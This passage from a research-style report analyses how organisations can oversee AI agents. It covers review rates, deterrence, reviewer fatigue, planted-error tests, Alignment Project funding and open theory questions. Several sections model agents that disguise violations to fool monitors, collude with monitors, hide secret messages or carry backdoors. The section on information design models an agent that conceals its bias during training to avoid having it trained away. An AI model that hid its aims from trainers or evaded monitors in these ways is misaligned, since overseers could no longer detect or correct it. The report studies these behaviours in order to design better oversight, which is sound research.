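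| Harmful share | Coverage needed, fixed catch rate | Coverage needed, inattentive reviewer | Deterrence rate | Pay per right output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | $25 |
| 2% | 62.5% | target out of reach | 12.5% | $62.50 |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | $125 |

A better agent needs less review if the catch rate is fixed. But if the reviewer is inattentive, the target can't be met once the agent's rate of harm improves from 5% to 2%, because even full review then leaves 1.1%. The review rate needed for deterrence depends on the catch rate, not on how often the agent has done harm. It rises from 12.5% to about 23% if the catch rate falls to 44%.

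At a harmful share of 1%, the coverage rule and the deterrence rule conflict. The agent already meets the target, so the coverage rule allows the organisation to stop reviewing. But if the agent behaves well only because of the reviews, harm will return once they stop. The organisation can't tell from a good record alone whether the agent would behave well without reviews.

The quality of the finished work may not improve with the agent either. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how long to check each draft. As long as the error rate is above the break-even point, a worker who checks optimally lets an error through in the same share of drafts however good the AI system is, so a better system only saves time. In the running case, two minutes of review leave a fifth of harmful actions undetected. By Lijo's formula, an agent five times as reliable would save two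 minutes on each reviewed action, and as many harmful actions would get through as before.

Lijo also tested AI reviewers on briefs that contained figures from company filings. When told that the drafting system made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Human reviewers might react less sharply. In Lijo's model, underestimating the error rate tenfold causes almost five times the loss of overestimating it tenfold, so it is safer to err toward a high estimate.

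Equally accurate agents can need different amounts of review. In the clinical audits by Chatrath and colleagues, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 were each right 75.7% of the time, but GLM-5.2 would have needed a review rate of 32% to qualify at the 76% target, compared with 21.3% for GPT-5.5 and 22.4% for Claude Opus 5.

Organisations also tend to give better agents more to do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November 2026. An agent that does harm in 1% of 5,000 actions takes 50 harmful actions, as many as one that does harm in 5% of 1,000, although the first meets a 1% target without any review. Each harmful action may also do more damage. If the agent in the running case became five times as reliable but each harmful action did ten times the damage, the break-even threshold would fall to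 about 0.09%. The 800 low-scoring actions would each have a risk of about 0.13%, which is above that threshold, so the organisation should review every action.

### Measurements that would decide between the models

Planting harmful actions among those the reviewer checks makes it possible to measure her catch rate and track how it changes. If 12 of her 240 daily actions are planted, 20 working days give 240 tests, enough to measure a catch rate near 80% to within about five percentage points. The timing of her misses helps to identify the cause. A catch rate that falls during the day and recovers by the next morning suggests fatigue. A rate that is low from the first review of the day, after weeks with little harm, suggests that she has stopped expecting to find any.

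Reviewers may also drift more slowly into approving out of habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Of those whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% moved towards approving more, and their comments suggested that habit explained this better than justified trust did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends recording how long a reviewer spends on each decision (dwell time). This could reveal such a drift before the catch rate has fallen far.

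Tests of this kind are routine in other fields. Pistillo and colleagues point out that US airport security adds fictitious weapons to screeners' X-ray images, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. They propose planting flaws throughout an AI company's agent activity to measure what the monitors and people together miss.

The break-even rule requires an estimate of the harm among low-scoring actions, which is much harder to get. To show with 95% confidence that their risk is below 0.9%, an organisation could check about 340 of them and find no harm. But if the true risk is 0.6%, a sample of 340 would be free of harm only about 12% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that the risk is below 0.9%, the organisation would then need nearly 8,000 carefully judged actions. A wrong decision about this group matters little in the running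 case, where reviewing all 800 actions unnecessarily would raise the total daily cost by about a tenth.

The organisation should also test its threshold on cases that were not used to choose it. When Chatrath and colleagues set thresholds to meet each reliability target exactly, only 46% of the resulting policies met their target on new cases. With a safety margin of five percentage points, 95% did.

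To find out whether deterrence works, the organisation can change the random review rate, tell the agent about the change, and count the harmful actions it proposes. More review always stops more of them, but only a strategic agent would propose fewer. Detecting a fall in the harmful share of proposals from 5% to 2.5% would take about 900 carefully judged proposals before the change and 900 after. If the share stays the same, random checks are still useful for estimating harm among the low-scoring actions, but the organisation has no reason to keep the rate at 12.5%.

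## Open questions suited to academic study

An organisation that plants errors or varies its review rate learns about its own reviewers and its own agent. For some questions, university researchers are better placed to find out what holds in general. A question suits them if they can state it precisely, work on it without access to unreleased models, draw on an established discipline, and recognise an answer when they have one. "Does a person stop a smaller share of dangerous commands late in the day than early on?" meets all four conditions, because a psychologist could study it with recorded commands from a public model and the answer would be a number with a margin of error. "Is human oversight of AI agents adequate?" fails the first and last conditions because it is too vague.

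### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, funds outside research through the Alignment Project. The project's agenda groups problems by academic discipline, so an economist can easily find the problems that need economics. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives two goals: to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that do not attempt them. UK AISI says it deliberately chose areas it thinks AI safety researchers underrate.

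UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* covers what a strategic AI system would choose to reveal, which safety mechanisms still work if the system has unexpected abilities, how agents with limited reasoning behave, and how AI systems might collude. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* concentrates on secret messages that a system could hide in ordinary-looking text and on backdoors, which make a system misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Neither list includes how much information a human reviewer can take in, but UK AISI welcomes proposals on unlisted problems.

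According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, first-round grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get computing resources and advice. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 466 institutions submitted more than 800 applications, 101 applications reached the full application stage, and 60 succeeded. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates the awards to 20 February 2026 and puts the fund at £27 million.

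Several of the funded projects concern the theory of oversight. Bergemann, Morris and colleagues received a grant to apply the economics of rules and information to AI systems, and their paper on agents with unknown aims and capabilities followed in September. Alex Smolin, of the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE), and Piotr Dworczak received a grant for a project on misalignment, robustness and trust (TSE, *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!*, 2026). Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system, and a study of the data that agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. Zhijing Jin proposes to use game theory for provable guarantees when several agents work together, according to CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organisation that backs the fund.

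UK AISI had planned to open another round in the summer of 2026. According to the fund's page, applications are now closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

### How review quality falls with load

Turan assumed a fatigue curve, and Anthropic's testers stopped fewer planted commands late in a session than early on. That drop could reflect tiredness, habit, or a difference between people who work long sessions and people who don't. Experimental psychologists could test how a reviewer's catch rate and false-block rate change as she reviews more actions, with the share of harmful actions held constant.

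A first experiment could give each participant a day's queue of 240 recorded actions, with 12 harmful ones at random positions. If the true catch rate falls from 80% in the first half of the day to 70% in the second, researchers would need about 290 harmful actions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. That would take about 50 participants if their verdicts are independent. At $30 an hour, the participants' time would cost about $12,000, well within the smallest grant.

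The same experiment could separate tiredness from rational inattention. Researchers would give a random half of the participants a long break at midday, and independently tell a random half, truthfully, that only 2% of their actions are harmful. Tired reviewers should recover after the break. Inattentive reviewers should miss more at the 2% share from the start of the day, and the break should make no difference to them. (At 2%, each participant would see only about five harmful actions, so this comparison would need more people.)

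A fitted curve would answer the question if its margins of error were narrow enough to rule out either a constant catch rate or Turan's loss of two percentage points per review. The result would be more useful if a second group found a similar curve for another kind of action, such as payments.

### How many bits a reviewer extracts

The reviewer in the running case extracts 0.089 bits per verdict, a figure calculated from assumed error rates. How many bits per verdict do real people extract in a specific task, such as approving commands, and how much more information does their screen contain? Information theory provides the measure, which psychologists have long used to study how well people distinguish sounds and lights.

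The fatigue experiment would already provide the data for a first estimate, because the researchers know which actions are harmful. They could ask experts to judge the same screens with as much time as they want. If the experts caught 95% of harmful actions and wrongly stopped 2% of harmless ones, they would extract 0.204 of the 0.286 bits in question. The screen would therefore contain at least 0.204 bits, and the hurried reviewers would be missing more than half of them. At most 0.082 bits could be absent from the screen, and reviewers would need better evidence to get those.

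A yes-or-no verdict also omits how sure the reviewer was. A rating from one to ten could provide more information, but the amount is harder to measure because chance patterns in small samples look like information. With 240 judgements, these patterns inflate the estimate by about 0.003 bits for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.027 bits for ten-point ratings. The error for ten-point ratings is nearly a third of the quantity being measured. Statistical corrections exist, but more data would also help.

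An answer would be the number of bits per verdict and per minute, with margins of error, for a published set of reusable tasks. Designers could then test whether a new approval screen raises these numbers. They would still have to report both error rates, since two reviewers with the same number of bits may make very different mistakes.

### Capacity when review adapts to past results

Azevedo's capacity formula assumes that a person picks tasks for review at random and that the agent's errors are independent. A sensible reviewer who finds an error, however, checks the next few actions more closely. How much information can the agent's outputs and the review log carry if she does this?

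Part of the answer is already known. Claude Shannon proved in 1956 that feedback does not raise the capacity of a channel without memory. By a similar argument, a reviewer gains nothing by adapting her choice of tasks if errors are independent and she chooses using only the log and earlier outputs. The problem changes if she also reacts to what she finds, because her choices then reveal information about her findings. For example, someone who sees from the log that she reviewed three tasks in a row can guess that she found an error in the first.

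The oversight problem changes if an agent's harmful actions come in runs. Suppose an agent alternates between good spells, when 1% of its actions are harmful, and bad spells, when 41% are. Bad spells last 20 actions on average and make up a tenth of all actions, so 5% of actions are harmful overall. But the action right after a harmful one is harmful about 32% of the time. Information theorists have studied channels that switch between two states like this since the 1960s, so this is a good first case to solve.

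A formula for the capacity, or nearly matching upper and lower bounds, would settle the question. It should depend on the review budget and the length of the spells, and it should reduce to Azevedo's formula when errors are independent and review is random. Few workplaces encode their tasks, so a companion result on how many errors the best adaptive policy catches would be more useful to organisations.

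### The two-sided information game with lasting states

In the warehouse example, the robot knows whether the shelf is faulty, and the operator knows how much she minds an accident. Only what the two have learned carries over from one round to the next. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* identifies as an open problem the case where actions have lasting effects that only the agent knows in advance.

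In the paper's software example, a chief executive without technical training oversees a coding agent that proposes to rewrite the login system. The agent has found a hidden fault that the rewrite would expose, and logins would then fail when many people use the product at once. If the rewrite goes ahead, the fault stays in the product and the agent's later proposals build on it.

Extending the one-round game, in which questions serve as warnings, to several rounds is a problem for control theory and game theory. In the one-round game, the robot's threshold for asking is a 12% chance that the operator minds an accident, however likely a fault is. If an accident also blocked the aisle and cost an operator who minds another 840 later, the threshold would fall to about 6%. But in a longer game, a question also affects which states the pair reaches, what each of them learns, and how many chances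 to correct the robot remain. A first step would be to solve a game with two rounds and two possible states by computer, and check whether the threshold still doesn't depend on the probability of a fault.

A proof that the best policy always has a threshold of this kind, or a single counterexample, would answer the question. Researchers could also drop the paper's assumption that the two sides' private facts are unrelated. For instance, if cautious operators tended to work in warehouses with older shelves, a robot that found a fault would also learn something about its operator.

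### The Oversight Game with human players

Overman and Bayati proved their results for a human and an agent, but all their experiments used a learned policy or a language model in place of the human. It is an open question whether real people and a learning agent would settle on the agent asking and the person overseeing, or drift toward the equilibrium in which neither does. Experimental economists routinely study which of several equilibria people reach.

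*Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* (2019) is a precedent. It modelled a supervisor who decides how much to watch a robot, and calculated how to keep the robot to safe plans with the least monitoring effort. Most of its human participants said they would prefer an algorithm to work out the best strategy for them.

People cannot play the thousands of rounds that a learning algorithm needs. Researchers could therefore train an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) against a simulated overseer, then have people oversee it in the same scenarios. Each participant's pay would depend on the shared payoff. In a second stage, the model would keep learning from people's responses.

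For the second stage, the theory predicts when the agent should stop asking questions. At the first risky decision in the smart-lock scenario, the expected harm is 32 and asking a question lowers the payoff by 3. If the person prevents the harm whenever she acts on a question, and her correction doesn't end the task, the agent should keep asking as long as she acts on more than about 9% of its questions. If she prevents the harm only 80% of the times she acts, the threshold is about 12%. The experiment would answer the research question if it showed how often pairs reach each equilibrium, how many harmful actions go ahead, and whether agents stop asking near the predicted threshold.

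### Verification when both sides choose strategically

The basic inspection game assumes the overseer catches violations at a fixed rate. In practice, an agent that wants to break a rule can choose how well to hide the violation, and the overseer can choose how thoroughly to look. What happens if neither side can commit to a policy in advance?

An agent's ability to hide violations changes how much review deterrence requires. In the earlier example with a gain of 1 and a required review rate of 12.5%, suppose that disguising a violation lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 and halves the catch rate. The overseer then needs a review rate above 22.5%. If the disguise lowers the payoff by 0.5 or more, 12.5% is again enough, because the disguise no longer benefits the agent. Game theorists could start by letting the overseer respond with longer inspections, then solve for both sides' choices together.

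Researchers can build on related work. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) combines payment proportional to results with partial inspections. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) raises the problem of enforcing audits triggered by unusual behaviour. An agent might learn to stay just below such a trigger. UK AISI asks how to prevent an agent from colluding with its monitor. Bergemann and colleagues study a weak AI monitor that may itself be biased but can observe a stronger agent's bias. They show that if the designer chooses the right menu of reward schemes, the monitor's best choice from it leads the agent to do exactly what the human wants, whatever the two biases are. This result covers AI monitors whose rewards can be freely adjusted, not human monitors such as a tired employee.

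A clear answer would be a theorem showing whether each side's rate still depends only on the other side's payoffs when agents can hide violations. Researchers could then test its predictions on open-weight models, but they would probably have to train the models under the inspection rule instead of just announcing it. In an experiment with two models and 240 runs, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) found that describing incentives in a prompt had no detectable effect on success.

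### Contracts when unknown actions may be catastrophic

Economists call the party who delegates work the principal. The principal often doesn't know everything the agent could do. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll proved that a contract paying the agent a fixed share of the output can still give the principal the best worst-case payoff, if at least one known action is worth more than it costs. The result assumes, as *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) sets out, that both parties care only about average payoffs, that the agent never has to pay money in, and that an indifferent agent does what is best for the principal.

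Suppose the known action costs the agent 20 and produces 100 on average. With a 50% share of the output, the agent earns 50 − 20 = 30. It will switch to an action the principal has never thought of only if that action also earns it at least 30. The agent's half of the new output must then be at least 30, so the principal's half is too, whatever else is true of the action. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a similar guarantee for a principal who knows only the average result of each action.

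UK AISI points out that Carroll's result assumes no action can severely harm the principal, which is hard to accept for an AI agent. For example, an action might cost nothing and produce 200 nine times out of ten, but otherwise cause a loss of 10,000. The agent shares the gains but pays none of the loss, so it expects 90, three times as much as before, while the principal expects to lose 910.

One could begin by limiting the possible loss. If no action can produce more than 200 or lose more than B, the 50% contract guarantees the principal only

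30 − 0.7B

The worst case is an action that produces 200 with probability 30% and loses B otherwise. The guarantee fails once B exceeds about 43. An approval gate or restricted permissions can lower B but may also block useful actions.

If nobody can limit B, a principal who considers only the worst case should never use the agent. UK AISI therefore asks for the best trade-off between reducing the probability of harm and keeping the system useful. *Friend or Foe* (2025) could help, because it traces the best achievable combinations of worst-case and best-case payoffs for a designer deciding what to share with an AI system that may or may not be aligned. Bergemann and colleagues also allow for agents with unknown capabilities, but their designer knows the full list of conceivable actions.

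Contract theorists would accept a proof of the best combination of pay and permissions for each weight on the worst case. They would also learn from an example where a fixed share is no longer the best form of pay. Even in Carroll's original setting, the principal can sometimes do strictly better than with a fixed share by choosing at random between two shares, according to *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024).

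### Information design when training can change the sender's aims

In economic models of persuasion, the sender has fixed aims, but a trainer can change an AI system's aims in response to what the system reports. UK AISI asks what happens when the system knows this and wants to avoid the change. The question belongs to information design, the branch of economics that covers cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion.

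A small model could start from the agent that wants to spend $10 more than each task requires. Its loss on a task is the square of the gap between what it spends and what it wants to spend. During training, the overseer finds out afterwards what each task required, and the first time the agent asks for too much, she trains the bias away. After training, she grants whatever it asks for.

If the agent reveals its bias on the first task, it gets the budget it wants once, but on every later task it will spend $10 less than it now wants and lose 100. If it asks for the right amount throughout training, it loses 100 on each training task and nothing afterwards. An agent that cares equally about all tasks therefore hides its bias whenever it expects more than one task after training, and the overseer learns nothing from its good record.

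An impatient agent hides only if training is short enough. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an unlimited number of later tasks, hiding is worthwhile only if training lasts no more than about 458 tasks. With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent would hide even if training lasted well over 1,000 tasks. An agent that cannot tell training from later use has no reason to hide, since it would have to ask for the right amount in both. This is one reason to study what an agent should remember. The project by Bergemann, Morris and colleagues includes such "memory design", because designers can build AI systems to forget.

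This model assumes that training removes a bias after one mistake, which real training does not do, and that the agent knows exactly what the overseer will do. An open question is when good behaviour in training is evidence of good aims once both assumptions are relaxed. UK AISI raises the same issue for debate, where a debater that knows it is in training might argue to preserve its aims instead of to win.

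### Questions that need a frontier laboratory

Bergemann and colleagues proved, without using an AI system, that the value of test scores for setting permissions depends on whether more capable agents are more or less biased. Finding out which is true of the most capable models requires testing them, preferably at several stages of training and before release. Only the companies that build the models, and outsiders they give access to, can do this. Pistillo and colleagues' proposal to plant flaws throughout a company's internal agent activity also requires such access.

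OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, divides the work between labs and outside researchers in much the same way. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company thinks frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on large-scale computing and advanced models, while outside teams are better able to pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap".

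Academics can test some theories themselves on open-weight models. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their delegation model to six pairs of these models and found that simple learning algorithms came close to the predicted contracts. This is good evidence that the theory can describe real systems, but an agent that can hide its aims from its trainers may behave quite differently from a small model that solves mathematics problems.

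### When AI systems can prove the theorems

AI systems now prove major theorems, so once someone has stated the capacity or contract problem precisely, the proof may take little human effort. This shifts academics' work towards formulating models and measuring people. Proofs were seldom the weak point of oversight theory. The inequality that Telukunta and colleagues rely on is true of every overseer, and one of Rodriguez Dominguez's assumptions already contains the conclusion, so a better proof would fix neither problem. Someone has to notice such problems and choose assumptions that fit real workplaces, although AI systems may come to do this well too. The need to measure people will last longer, because an AI system can design the fatigue experiment and analyse the results but can't find out how quickly reviewers tire without observing some.
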